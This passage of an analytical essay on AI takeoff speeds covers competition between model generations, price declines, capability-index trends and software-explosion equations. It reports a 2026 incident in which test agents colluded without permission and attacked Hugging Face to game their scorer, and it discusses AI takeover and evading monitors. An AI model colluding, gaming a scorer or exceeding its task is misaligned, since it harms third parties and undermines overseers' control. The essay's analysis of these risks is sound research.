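If a new system competes with a person on 4% of its tasks and with an older AI on the rest, about half of the value it adds comes from that 4%. Christiano's premise could hold for most of a new system's tasks but not for the ones that add most of its value.

The ladder model also gives a value for being the best for a while:

Value of the lead = yearly profit ÷ (interest rate + expected replacements per year)

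At 10% interest, a product that lasts five years on average before a better one replaces it is worth about 3.3 years of profit. A product that lasts six months on average is worth less than half a year's profit. This should make developers reluctant to pay for an expensive training run if they expect a rival to release a better model soon afterwards. They have kept paying, which suggests they expect each generation to open up valuable new tasks, or expect to make the next one themselves.

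The model describes customers, who can buy from either seller. In a war or a hacking attempt, however, a slightly better system may win outright. An AI that saves only $4 on a contract could still be the first able to break into a rival's data centre.

### Falling prices

Once AI can do a task, the price of using AI for it falls quickly. *Epoch AI's Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year. At that rate, AI as good as the $10 system would cost $1 or $2 a year later. A new system that cost $6 would then have no advantage over it at reviewing contracts, even if the lawyer still charged $100.

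How fast prices fall varies greatly with the task. *The Price of Progress* cites an Epoch AI estimate that prices may be falling between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. It also cites research finding that the cost of passing fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH 500, a set of mathematics problems, but only about threefold a year on AIME 2024, a harder set.

Epoch AI takes the price cuts as a sign of both greater efficiency and a more competitive market. A company with no rivals would have little reason to pass on a tenfold saving if its customers' only alternative was to pay a person $100. The price cuts are therefore fairly good evidence that AI systems compete with one another at tasks they can already do.

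Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that the price of economy models halves every 1.10 years and that of mid-range models every 1.55 years, while flagship prices follow almost no exponential trend. Even economy and mid-range prices fall more slowly than the price of a fixed capability, probably because Du tracked product categories, and the cheap models of 2026 are much better than the cheap models of 2023.

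Du attributes the flagship result to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and cost on average 31.5 times as much as other models. A developer could charge that much if its newest model did work that otherwise only a person could do. But high prices may also reflect the cost of running the models. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* points out that harder tasks often take more steps, which add to the cost of each use. A developer can spread the cost of training over all its customers, but it can't spread the cost of these steps in the same way.

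### Switching models and retiring them

When customers adopt a newer model, it tends to replace an older one from the same supplier. In 2025, Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, surveyed businesses and developers building on language models. Over the previous year, 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same supplier, 11% had changed supplier, and 23% had done neither.

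A company that owns both generations can withdraw the older one, which is a problem for the argument that predecessors spread the gains. If nobody else had anything similar, the customer with a contract to review would have to go back to the lawyer, and the company could charge almost $100 for work that cost it $6. But if a rival's system could do the work for $12, the company could charge only about $12. Withdrawing a predecessor is therefore most profitable when a developer is far ahead of everyone else, which is also when outsiders would most need the predecessor.

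Developers withdraw old models, so far mostly for ordinary reasons such as the cost of running a model that few people use. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the earlier model GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users complained, and within days the company restored it for paying customers. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure understates the model's popularity, because most users no longer had access to it. All users had newer models available, so none had to go back to doing the work without AI.

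Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but people outside the company can use an older model only if Anthropic lets them. Open-weight models give outsiders more protection, because anyone can download one and keep using it whatever its developer later decides. *Epoch AI’s Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* finds that the best open-weight models that can run on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the frontier, although a year could be a long time during a takeoff.

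### Employment

The word "computer" used to mean a person who did calculations for a living. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman note in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that NASA employed human computers until the 1960s, and that a $10 calculator can now do sums that no person could. The first machines took work from people, but since there are no human computers left, a better calculator today takes sales from other calculators instead.

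If AI follows the same pattern, a new generation should reduce employment mainly in work that earlier AI did badly. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) looked for early signs of this in American payroll records. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. The losses were mostly in jobs where AI tends to do the work itself rather than help a person do it.

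This suggests that AI had begun to compete with beginners but not yet with experienced staff. The evidence is far from conclusive, because interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and technology companies cut hiring after recruiting heavily during the pandemic. The researchers compared workers within the same firms to allow for such changes, but a firm may still treat its junior programmers differently from its other junior staff for reasons unrelated to AI.

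Steady total employment in the United States is weak evidence about whether AI competes with older AI or with people. New systems may be replacing older software, businesses may be slow to adopt them, or people may be using them to do additional work. Employment figures for particular occupations are more useful, especially if researchers can compare them before and after the release of a model that can do a new kind of task.

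### People with AI helpers

Barak and Edelman apply similar reasoning to the fear that AI will take over the world. In a 2022 essay, they argue that a future AI would have to overpower people who had other AI systems to help them, though people often picture it facing humanity as it is now. They imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI.

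Their argument depends on a distinction between short-term and long-term goals. An AI with a short-term goal produces something that people can judge on its own merits, such as a bridge design or a piece of software. An AI with a long-term goal, such as raising a company's value over ten years, needs a strategy that nobody can judge with confidence until someone has carried it out. Barak and Edelman say that people would lose control only if two things were true:

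- Somebody builds a powerful AI with long-term goals.
- In several important fields, only AI with long-term goals is powerful.

They are willing to assume the first but doubt the second. If they are right, people could get most of the benefits of AI from systems that never plan far ahead, and could use those systems against an AI that does.

Their main reason is that extra intelligence helps less as plans get longer. A sophisticated weather model does much better than a simple rule over a few days, but not over several months. They think business and politics become unpredictable in a similar way. As evidence, they cite Swedish army test scores. Men who went on to run companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.2 for future doctors, although the executives earned three times as much.

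Several people disputed this in a forum discussion of the essay *AI will change the world but won't take it over*. One pointed out that companies that choose executives for several qualities at once will end up with executives of lower average intelligence, even if more intelligence is always a large advantage. The test scores also come only from people, so they provide little evidence about a system far more intelligent than anyone who has ever run a company.

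Vanessa Kosoy, another participant, thought the essay misapplied the theory of chaotic systems. Small errors in measuring today's weather eventually make a forecast useless because the weather stays within a limited range. But wealth and technology have kept growing for a long time, so whoever is better at accumulating them may keep pulling ahead. A co-author replied that simple rules are enough to predict such long-run trends, and that whatever they miss is mostly noise. This is a reasonable point about forecasting, but a project that invents new technology can change the trend.

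Someone else in the discussion argued that an AI with no advantage in long-term planning would avoid it, and could instead make short plans that used the skills it did have, such as hacking into large numbers of computers. Barak and Edelman regard hacking as a short-term task, since anyone can check whether a break-in works, and they expect people to use AI to make their systems secure. How well that works depends on the AI available to the defenders. If the attacker finds weaknesses that no earlier system could find, the defenders have the same problem as a company whose old AI cannot do the task.

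Barak and Edelman also expected long-term planning to be hard to train. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and learns from a reward, which may come only at the end. If each step has a 1% chance of a fatal mistake, about 37% of 100-step attempts succeed, but only about one in 23,000 attempts of 1,000 steps. When they wrote the essay, reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games and other simple settings. The obstacle has proved smaller than it looked, since developers have now used reinforcement learning widely to train language models, some of which can work on a task for days.

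Developers also have commercial reasons to train AI on longer-term results. A participant in the discussion gave the example of an AI that writes code to help run a business. Its developer could have people judge each piece of work, or could run the code and measure how well it works. The second method probably produces a more useful system. But the AI might learn to make its results look good for a short time, and the developer could respond by judging them over a longer period. If many companies did this, they would gradually produce systems with longer-term goals, even if none of them intended to.

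Chess provides some evidence about how long a person with an AI helper can stay competitive. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a person and a chess program consistently beat programs playing alone. Barak and Edelman say in a footnote that there seems to have been no major tournament for such teams since AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, presumably because the person would no longer add anything. If running a company goes the same way, a firm with a human chief executive would be only as good as its AI advisers. People might still have an advantage outside chess, because customers and allies may trust them more than an AI acting alone.

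### AI systems that cooperate

People with AI helpers also need those helpers to stay on their side, because an older AI would offer little protection against a newer one if the two worked together.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were meant to work separately on a cybersecurity test cooperated without permission. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with help from Redwood Research. According to its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. They recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task but joined anyway, partly from a general inclination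 to help their "peers".

Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. This counts against Barak and Edelman's argument that an AI trained to do well on each task separately would not accept a low score on one task for the sake of later ones. However, many of the agents had little to lose, because their tasks were impossible or they thought the scorer would disqualify them. A researcher also told METR that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, which may explain some of their behaviour.

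The incident shows that hundreds of AI agents can work together on a project that nobody assigned them, but it provides very little evidence about cooperation between generations. About 95% of the agents were copies of a single internal research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public. All the agents came from one developer and were taking the same test. METR did not compare an older generation with a newer one, and the agents were instructed to attack test software, not to guard against one another. An older model told to watch a newer one might behave quite differently, especially if the two came from competing companies.

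The investigation itself was closer to what Barak and Edelman had in mind. Three people spent six days at OpenAI and used GPT-5.6 Sol to go through more than a thousand very long transcripts, which they could not have read unaided in that time. The AI helpers made mistakes that the investigators took a while to notice, and often accepted the point of view of the agents they were studying. One did not mention that an agent's behaviour had been plainly malicious and deceptive. METR found no specific case in which the helpers lied, but could not rule it out, because copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. Investigators could reduce this risk by using another company's model, if one was available that could follow what the agents had done.

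## Whether capability rises in small steps or in jumps

A new AI system competes mainly with its predecessor only if the two are fairly close in ability. Researchers have measured more than three years of steps between successive leading systems, but how sudden those steps look depends a good deal on the scale used to measure them.

### One improvement on two scales

Suppose a task has ten steps and a single mistake ruins it. If an AI gets each step right with probability p, it completes the whole task with probability p¹⁰:

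| Success rate on each step | Success rate on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Someone who counted completed tasks would see almost no improvement until the AI got about 70% of steps right, and then a rapid rise, even though its accuracy on single steps had improved steadily throughout.

Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected many tasks, such as adding large numbers, on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called these abilities "emergent" because nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the suddenness came mostly from the scoring. In one large collection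 of tasks, more than 92% of the apparent jumps occurred under two scoring rules, neither of which gave credit for an answer that was nearly right. When they rescored arithmetic problems by how close each answer was, performance improved smoothly with model size.

The critics showed that a sudden rise in test scores doesn't require a sudden change in the model. But sometimes the all-or-nothing score matters most. An accountant, for example, can't use a total with one wrong digit. Whether a success rate is high enough also depends on the consequences of failure. If a programmer can check each attempt automatically, an AI that succeeds 11% of the time may already be useful, because it needs only about nine attempts on average. If the AI is steering a cargo ship, even 90% is far too low. The same new model could therefore be a minor upgrade for the programmer and still be useless to the shipping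 company.

### Jumps in earlier technologies

AI Impacts spent several years looking for sudden jumps in the history of technology. The method, which AI Impacts (2019) describes, was to express each jump in years of earlier progress:

Size of jump = (improvement over the last record ÷ earlier yearly improvement) − years since the last record

For example, suppose a record had been rising by 2 units a year, and after a five-year wait somebody beat it by 50 units. That is 25 years of progress in five years, so the jump measures 20 years. Because the formula subtracts the wait, a century without progress followed by a century's worth of progress doesn't count as a jump.

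*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reported results for 37 trends. Ten events clearly put a technology more than 100 years ahead of its earlier trend, and five more put one between 10 and 100 years ahead. Another 48 events beat the best-guess trend by at least ten years, but the earlier record was too unclear for this to mean much.

Nuclear weapons, the exception that Christiano concedes, were among the ten. Over roughly a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. At the earlier percentage rate of improvement, that increase would have taken more than 5,000 years.

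In other cases, the size of the jump depends heavily on which curve one expects the trend to follow. The *Great Eastern*, a nineteenth-century steamship, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. If one expects ships to grow by a steady amount or a steady percentage each year, it was around 400 years ahead of the trend. But the growth of British warships had been accelerating, and on that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead.

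Some jumps occurred because a gradually improving technology reached a threshold. Ships were the fastest way across the Atlantic until 1919, when two pilots crossed it non-stop at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Aircraft had been getting faster since 1903, but none could fly far enough until 1919. The Wright brothers' first aircraft was about as fast as the record liner of 1909, so if it could have crossed the ocean, it would have been six years ahead of the trend for ships.

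Anyone who had followed the range of aircraft could have seen this jump coming. Several other teams were preparing to make the flight, so others would probably soon be able to do it too. The flight crossed a threshold of the kind Yudkowsky describes, but competitors were close behind, as Christiano would expect.

AI Impacts warns that its sample is heavily skewed towards large jumps, because it aimed to learn how easy they are to find and when they happen. It began with around 90 suggestions, many from people it had asked for examples of sudden progress, and found others by searching for images of abrupt graphs. About 50 suggestions remained unfinished or untouched. Finding ten jumps in 37 trends therefore doesn't show that about a quarter of technologies jump. The study is good evidence that large jumps happen, but it can't be used to estimate how likely one is in AI.

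### The record since GPT-4

The longest series of capability scores for AI as a whole is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. Globaia, which charts the index, explains that the scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score at 130 and GPT-5's at 150, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with other models' scores. Epoch AI also recalculates the whole index as it adds models and benchmarks, which can change older scores by a few points.

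These are some of the models that set a new record:

| Model | Release | ECI | Gain over the previous record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 | 0.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | 1.2 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 6.6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 3.2 |
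| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 0.8 |

The rate of progress roughly doubled during 2024. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. An earlier Epoch AI analysis put the rates at about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, but it included scores from as far back as 2021, which are much less certain.

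The largest single step in the series was o1-mini, which beat the previous record by 6.6 points after 12 weeks. At 6 points a year, this was just over a year's progress, so AI Impacts' formula gives a jump of about ten months. That is far below the ten years AI Impacts requires for a "substantial" jump, but ten years is too strict a test for a field moving this quickly. If OpenAI had followed GPT-4 the next day with a model as good as Claude Fable 5, the world would have skipped more than three years of AI development, and the formula would still give a jump of only about six years.

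The change in 2024 also lasted, so it looks more like a new rate of progress than a single leap. Grace noticed the same pattern in some of her cases. For example, a new class of superconductors, discovered in 1986, beat the old temperature record by a wide margin the following year and then kept improving much faster than earlier materials had.

Since the release of o1-mini, the steps have averaged about 2 points, or eight weeks of progress at the new rate. This fits Christiano's picture well, although the measurements are too rough to rule out small jumps. Epoch AI's 90% range for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, which covers more than five months of progress.

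Newer models have stayed close to the trend. Epoch AI fitted its trend line to record-setting models up to June 2026, and extending it to early September gives 165.3. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released that month, scored 166. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the advance was uneven. Astra scored 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 had 167. Someone using these models for mathematics would therefore have seen a bigger improvement than the overall score suggests, while someone using them for programming might have seen none.

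The trend implies a score of about 168 for mid-November 2026, with a 90% range from 164 to 174. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced two versions of a new model on 9 November, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra followed within days. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra now top the ECI.

They also lead a separate index. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points more than GPT-6 Astra and came second to Fable 5.2. A smaller model, GPT-6.2 Sol, matched GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task, less than three months after GPT-6 Astra came out. These results are hard to compare with the longer record because, as Globaia notes, the latest version of the index has scores only for the newest models.

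Both indices could miss faster progress in unreleased models. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic, which Zvi reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, refers to one of these models.

### Two measures that rose faster

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model can complete at a given success rate. At a 50% success rate, METR put it at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The increase looks far larger than on the ECI, where the same three models scored 126, 150 and 155.

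Both measures can describe the same steady progress. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* calculates that horizons have grown about tenfold a year since 2024, compared with about threefold a year before then. Growth at a constant multiple would be a straight line on a chart where each step up the axis is a doubling. The acceleration came at about the same time on both measures, though estimates of its size vary. Epoch AI finds that growth in METR's horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024, while the forum post calculates that the doubling time halved, from seven months to three and a half.

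The post predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once developers could no longer rapidly increase the share of computing power they spent on reinforcement learning. By May 2026 there was little sign of this. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, estimated that horizons at an 80% success rate were doubling every 4.2 months.

Whether progress looks like a jump also depends on the chosen success rate. By one estimate, Opus 4.6 could do 14-hour tasks half the time but only one-hour tasks 80% of the time. Its 50% horizon looked like a leap and excited some people in the forum discussion, but others pointed out that its 80% horizon was on a straight line through OpenAI's earlier models o3 and GPT-5.2. Some METR staff reportedly thought measurement noise had raised the 50% figures for recent models.

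METR's test then became too easy to measure horizons precisely. METR estimates a horizon from how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. If the model completes almost every task, there are too few failures to show where its success rate would drop to half. METR therefore gives only "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and considers any figure above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A sudden jump from 20 hours to 100 would be almost undetectable on this measure.

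Scores on ARC-AGI-3 are the clearest recent example of a sudden rise. The test is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out, and people can solve all of them. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best AI score was 0.5% when the test was released in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September with the standard software ARC Prize uses to compare models.

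OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a score of 99.9% instead. ARC Prize also recorded that score, on the same day, but with software that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's context. The 37-point difference therefore came from the software around the model. This supports Yudkowsky's claim that a small change in technology can greatly change what a system can do. But rivals can probably copy such software more easily than they can train a better model.

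Between March and September, the best ECI score rose by only about 7 points, close to its usual six-month gain. The contrast comes partly from how people design benchmarks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) notes that designers often set the difficulty by what earlier AI could do. Scores on a test that the best models almost completely fail will start near zero, then rise sharply if ordinary progress carries the next few models past the difficult part. As with AI Impacts' list of technologies, the choice of cases makes sudden rises easier to find.

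### Was Claude Mythos Preview a jump?

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is the most likely candidate for a recent break in the trend. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* sets out the evidence on both sides. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which probably includes more tests of coding and long autonomous tasks, Mythos represented about six months of progress in two months. Todd calculated that its METR horizon might be around 40 hours at a 50% success rate, longer than any task in METR's test.

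The evidence from cybersecurity also suggests a jump. In 2026, AISI found that AI was improving on AISI's cyber tasks faster than the earlier trend. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that disclosures of software vulnerabilities spiked after Mythos, and interprets this as a sign that AI was finding them on a large scale. The spike could partly reflect more people using AI to look for flaws, but they would have had little reason to use a model that couldn't find any.

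On Epoch AI's scale, however, outside estimates put Mythos at about 161. The trend value for early April was 159.6, so Mythos was about five weeks ahead of the trend and well within the expected range. Todd had heard that 161 was probably slightly too high.

A commenter on Todd's essay pointed out that both results came from the same Anthropic data. The outside estimate converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's scale. The results differ because they compare Mythos with different models. Anthropic's previous best model, Opus 4.6, had scored 155, and Mythos scored 161 two months later, a gain that would ordinarily take about five months. But the best model anyone had released was GPT-5.4 Pro, at 158.6. Mythos was only about two months of ordinary progress ahead of that model, and it arrived one month later.

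Anthropic therefore seems to have been catching up as well as moving ahead. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 later in April, so even the estimated lead in general ability lasted only a few weeks. Todd also thought Anthropic might have used an unusually large amount of computing power to train Mythos, which cost about five times as much to use as its earlier models. Such an increase would bring future progress forward once, but Anthropic couldn't repeat it with every generation. He thought it less likely that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research enough to explain the result.

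He suggested watching whether the next one or two big releases were also above trend. They were, but only slightly. GPT-5.5 Pro was 1.6 points above Epoch AI's trend line, Claude Fable 5 was 0.5 above and GPT-6 Astra was about 0.7 above. So Mythos probably wasn't a jump in general ability, though it may well have been one in finding and exploiting software flaws.

Not everyone can use that ability. Anthropic now sells each new version of the model as Claude Fable, with strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, and gives approved organisations access to the same model with fewer restrictions as Claude Mythos. The best tool for finding flaws that is available to people outside those organisations may be noticeably worse than the best that exists.

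### Why a smooth index can hide a threshold

The steady rise of the ECI is the best evidence for Christiano's view that each generation has a predecessor of similar ability. It is much weaker evidence for his further claim that the predecessor will be nearly as useful. The index averages many abilities, but a particular use may depend on a single ability that the best models still lack. Learning from experience may be one such ability. *The Epoch Brief* reports that AI systems did badly at a complex board game that Epoch AI uses to test for it. If a later model learned well from experience, its average score might rise by only a few points, but an employer could suddenly trust it with jobs that take months to master.

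Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work shows that AI models can earn most of the points on a set of tasks before any of them meets the standard for an employee. Hong and colleagues gave AI systems tasks that the organisation's staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded the results by the standards they expect of human work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in a later test, neither of these newer models nor any of four others met the standard for an employee.

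People who expect bottlenecks would predict this gap between test scores and usable work. It could close gradually, if models reach the required standard in graphic design one year and in research planning the next. The economy would then change in many small steps, as Christiano expects, though each step might feel sudden to the people whose work it affects. Yudkowsky's view would be more plausible if a single threshold mattered far more than the rest, as he thinks one did in human evolution. An AI might cross such a threshold when it became able to do AI research without human help, or to hide from the people monitoring it.

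Even then, other developers might soon follow the first one across the threshold. At 14 points a year, a rival three points behind on the ECI would reach the same level about 11 weeks later. A company selling accounting software could do little to shut out its competitors in that time, but it might be long enough for an AI that could break into its rivals' computers. The view that a small lead can become decisive therefore doesn't depend on a jump in the index.

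## Whether each generation speeds up the next

Even if each new AI system is only a little better than the last, new systems could arrive faster and faster once AI does much of the research. Most takeoff models use the same equation to weigh the extra research effort against the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

### The growth equation

Let S be software efficiency, meaning how much AI work a developer can get out of a fixed set of chips. If S doubles, the same chips can run twice as many copies of an equally good AI. The equation comes from a model of innovation that Charles Jones published in 1995:

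Growth rate of S = k × L^λ × S^(−β)

L is the amount of research labour, and k is a constant unrelated to the k in Yudkowsky's reactor. λ measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is lower, progress speeds up by less because researchers partly duplicate one another's work. β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as the software gets better.

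The returns to research are r = λ ÷ β. When λ is 1, an r of 2 means software efficiency doubles twice each time cumulative research doubles.

Now suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. Better software runs more AI researchers, so L rises in step with S, and the growth rate becomes proportional to S^(λ−β). Each doubling of S therefore takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. If λ is 1 and the first doubling takes four months, the next ones go like this:

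| Doubling of software efficiency | Months needed if r = 2 | Months needed if r = 1 | Months needed if r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 2nd | 2.8 | 4.0 | 5.4 |
| 3rd | 2.0 | 4.0 | 7.2 |
| 4th | 1.4 | 4.0 | 9.8 |
| 5th | 1.0 | 4.0 | 13.1 |
| Total improvement after one year | 68-fold | 8-fold | 5-fold |

With r = 2, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the last, and infinitely many doublings would fit into less than 14 months. With r = 0.7, each takes 1.35 times as long as the last, so progress slows down.

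Progress that is slowing can still be very fast. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, consider a case where r is 0.7 but the first doubling of software efficiency takes only a month, because millions of AI researchers have just started work. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so efficiency rises about 30-fold in a little under a year.

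r determines whether the doublings get shorter, but how quickly they shorten also depends on λ. Suppose r is still 2, but researchers duplicate so much work that λ is only 0.5. Each doubling then takes 0.84 times as long as the last, and the whole series lasts about 25 months instead of 14.

These numbers matter for Christiano's argument, which depends on people having time to use each generation before the next arrives. If each doubling produced a new generation, with r = 2 the sixth would arrive only three weeks after the fifth. With r = 0.7, each generation would remain the best available for longer than the one before, and the economy would have a better chance of catching up.

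### Why the doublings have to stop

Every program needs some computing power to do useful work, so S can't really become infinite. As software approaches its physical limits, improvements run out and r falls towards zero. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on a chip. If today's kernels run at half the speed the chip allows, researchers can double their speed only once.

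Nobody knows how far away the overall limit is. Its distance has a large effect on how capable AI becomes but almost none on how long the explosion lasts. When r = 2, for example, the first ten doublings take 13.2 months and make software about a thousand times as efficient. Another 20 would take less than two weeks and make it a million times more efficient still.

Training time would probably slow progress well before then. A developer can't produce a new generation every three weeks if each one needs a three-month training run. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also make training more efficient, so runs could get shorter as progress sped up. This would help, but a developer that uses a gain to halve the length of a run can't also use it to train a better model in the original time. Some improvements avoid the problem because they change only the software around a model, as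 in the ARC-AGI-3 result.

### Davidson's starting point

Much of the recent modelling builds on Tom Davidson's 2023 report, *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds*. He combined chips and software into one quantity, effective compute, by multiplying the computing power used to train a system by the efficiency of its software. He assumed that AI trained with more effective compute can do more of the tasks people do.

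The length of a takeoff depends on how much more effective compute full automation needs than partial automation, and on how quickly effective compute grows. Suppose AI able to do every job needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them. The takeoff lasts four years if effective compute grows tenfold a year, and about two years and eight months if it grows 30-fold.

In Davidson's model, growth speeds up during the takeoff because AI takes over part of the work of designing chips and writing software, and the economic growth it brings pays for more chips. This is how he arrived at a takeoff of about three years. But factories take years to build, so people who doubted a fast takeoff could argue that hardware would slow it down. Forethought's later work left hardware out of the feedback loop to see whether software progress could accelerate by itself.

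### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI does all the research, because human researchers face the same falling returns. If progress has been fairly steady, r is roughly:

r = growth rate of software efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort

Eth and Davidson concluded that the efficiency of AI software doubles about every six months. For language models, they averaged two rough figures. The computing power needed to train a model to a given standard had been halving about every eight months, and the cost of running one had been halving about every 3.6 months. The first figure left out improvements that developers make after the main training run, and the second included the effect of cheaper hardware.

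Estimates of r itself come from several areas of computing. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated it for language models and computer vision, among others, while Eth and Davidson took theirs from earlier work by Epoch AI:

| Field | Central estimate of r | Range | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 | Ho and Whitfill |
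| Computer vision | 1.3 | 0.7–2.1 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | Eth and Davidson |
| Reinforcement learning (use of training data) | 1.6 | – | Eth and Davidson |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | – | Eth and Davidson |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | – | Eth and Davidson |
| Boolean satisfiability, a type of logic puzzle | 3.5 | – | Eth and Davidson |

Most of these estimates are above 1, which favours acceleration. But Ho and Whitfill warn that the data on both research effort and results are very imperfect. For instance, Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision measures research effort by counting researchers, which misses changes in their ability or computing power.

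*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) shows how much the answer depends on the measure of efficiency. Tadepalli estimates that the number of researchers at leading laboratories grows about 2.4-fold a year. After allowing for cheaper hardware, the price of running open-weight models at a fixed score on a science test implies that efficiency grows 3.2-fold a year, which gives an r of about 1.4. Estimates of training efficiency in language models and computer vision give about 1.2 and 1.1, while a fourth estimate gives only 0.1.

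The lowest figure comes from a study in which researchers retrained old model designs with and without particular improvements. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Improvements that help more in larger training runs contributed a factor of 2,700, and improvements that don't depend on scale contributed a factor of only 2.6. If developers couldn't get more chips, they might have to rely mostly on the second kind, and software progress would nearly stop.

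Developers were getting more computing power every year, so they had good reason to look for methods that would work at large scale. If the supply of chips had not grown, they might have found more methods that didn't need large scale. The study is therefore strong evidence about which improvements people found, but weaker evidence about which ones they could have found.

Efficiency figures also leave out some AI progress. Eth and Davidson point out that AI has become more useful mainly by doing new things, not by doing old things more efficiently. If new abilities also make AI a better researcher, the true value of r is higher than the efficiency figures suggest.

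### How many years of progress could fit into one

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden used a central value of 1.2 for r, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They estimated that if AI fully automated AI research, there was about a 60% chance that it would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

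The initial increase in research effort can matter as much as r. Eth and Davidson guess that full automation might cut the time software takes to double from about six months to one or two. If it fell to one month and stayed there, software would double 12 times in a year, which would take six years at the earlier pace. Even with r = 0.7, the first year would bring nearly three years' worth of software progress. But recent AI progress has also come from additional chips, so overall AI progress would speed up less than these figures suggest.

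In a forum discussion of the Forethought paper, one reader objected that about half the inputs to one of its main estimates were guesses by five laboratory employees, and worried that people would mistake the formal presentation for evidence. This is a fair criticism of the percentages. The paper is more useful for showing that an explosion could be modest, since in many earlier arguments the only possible outcomes were no explosion or an almost instant leap.

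### Computing power as a bottleneck

The calculations so far leave out the computing power that researchers need for experiments. If the number of chips is fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers doesn't double the number of experiments they can run.

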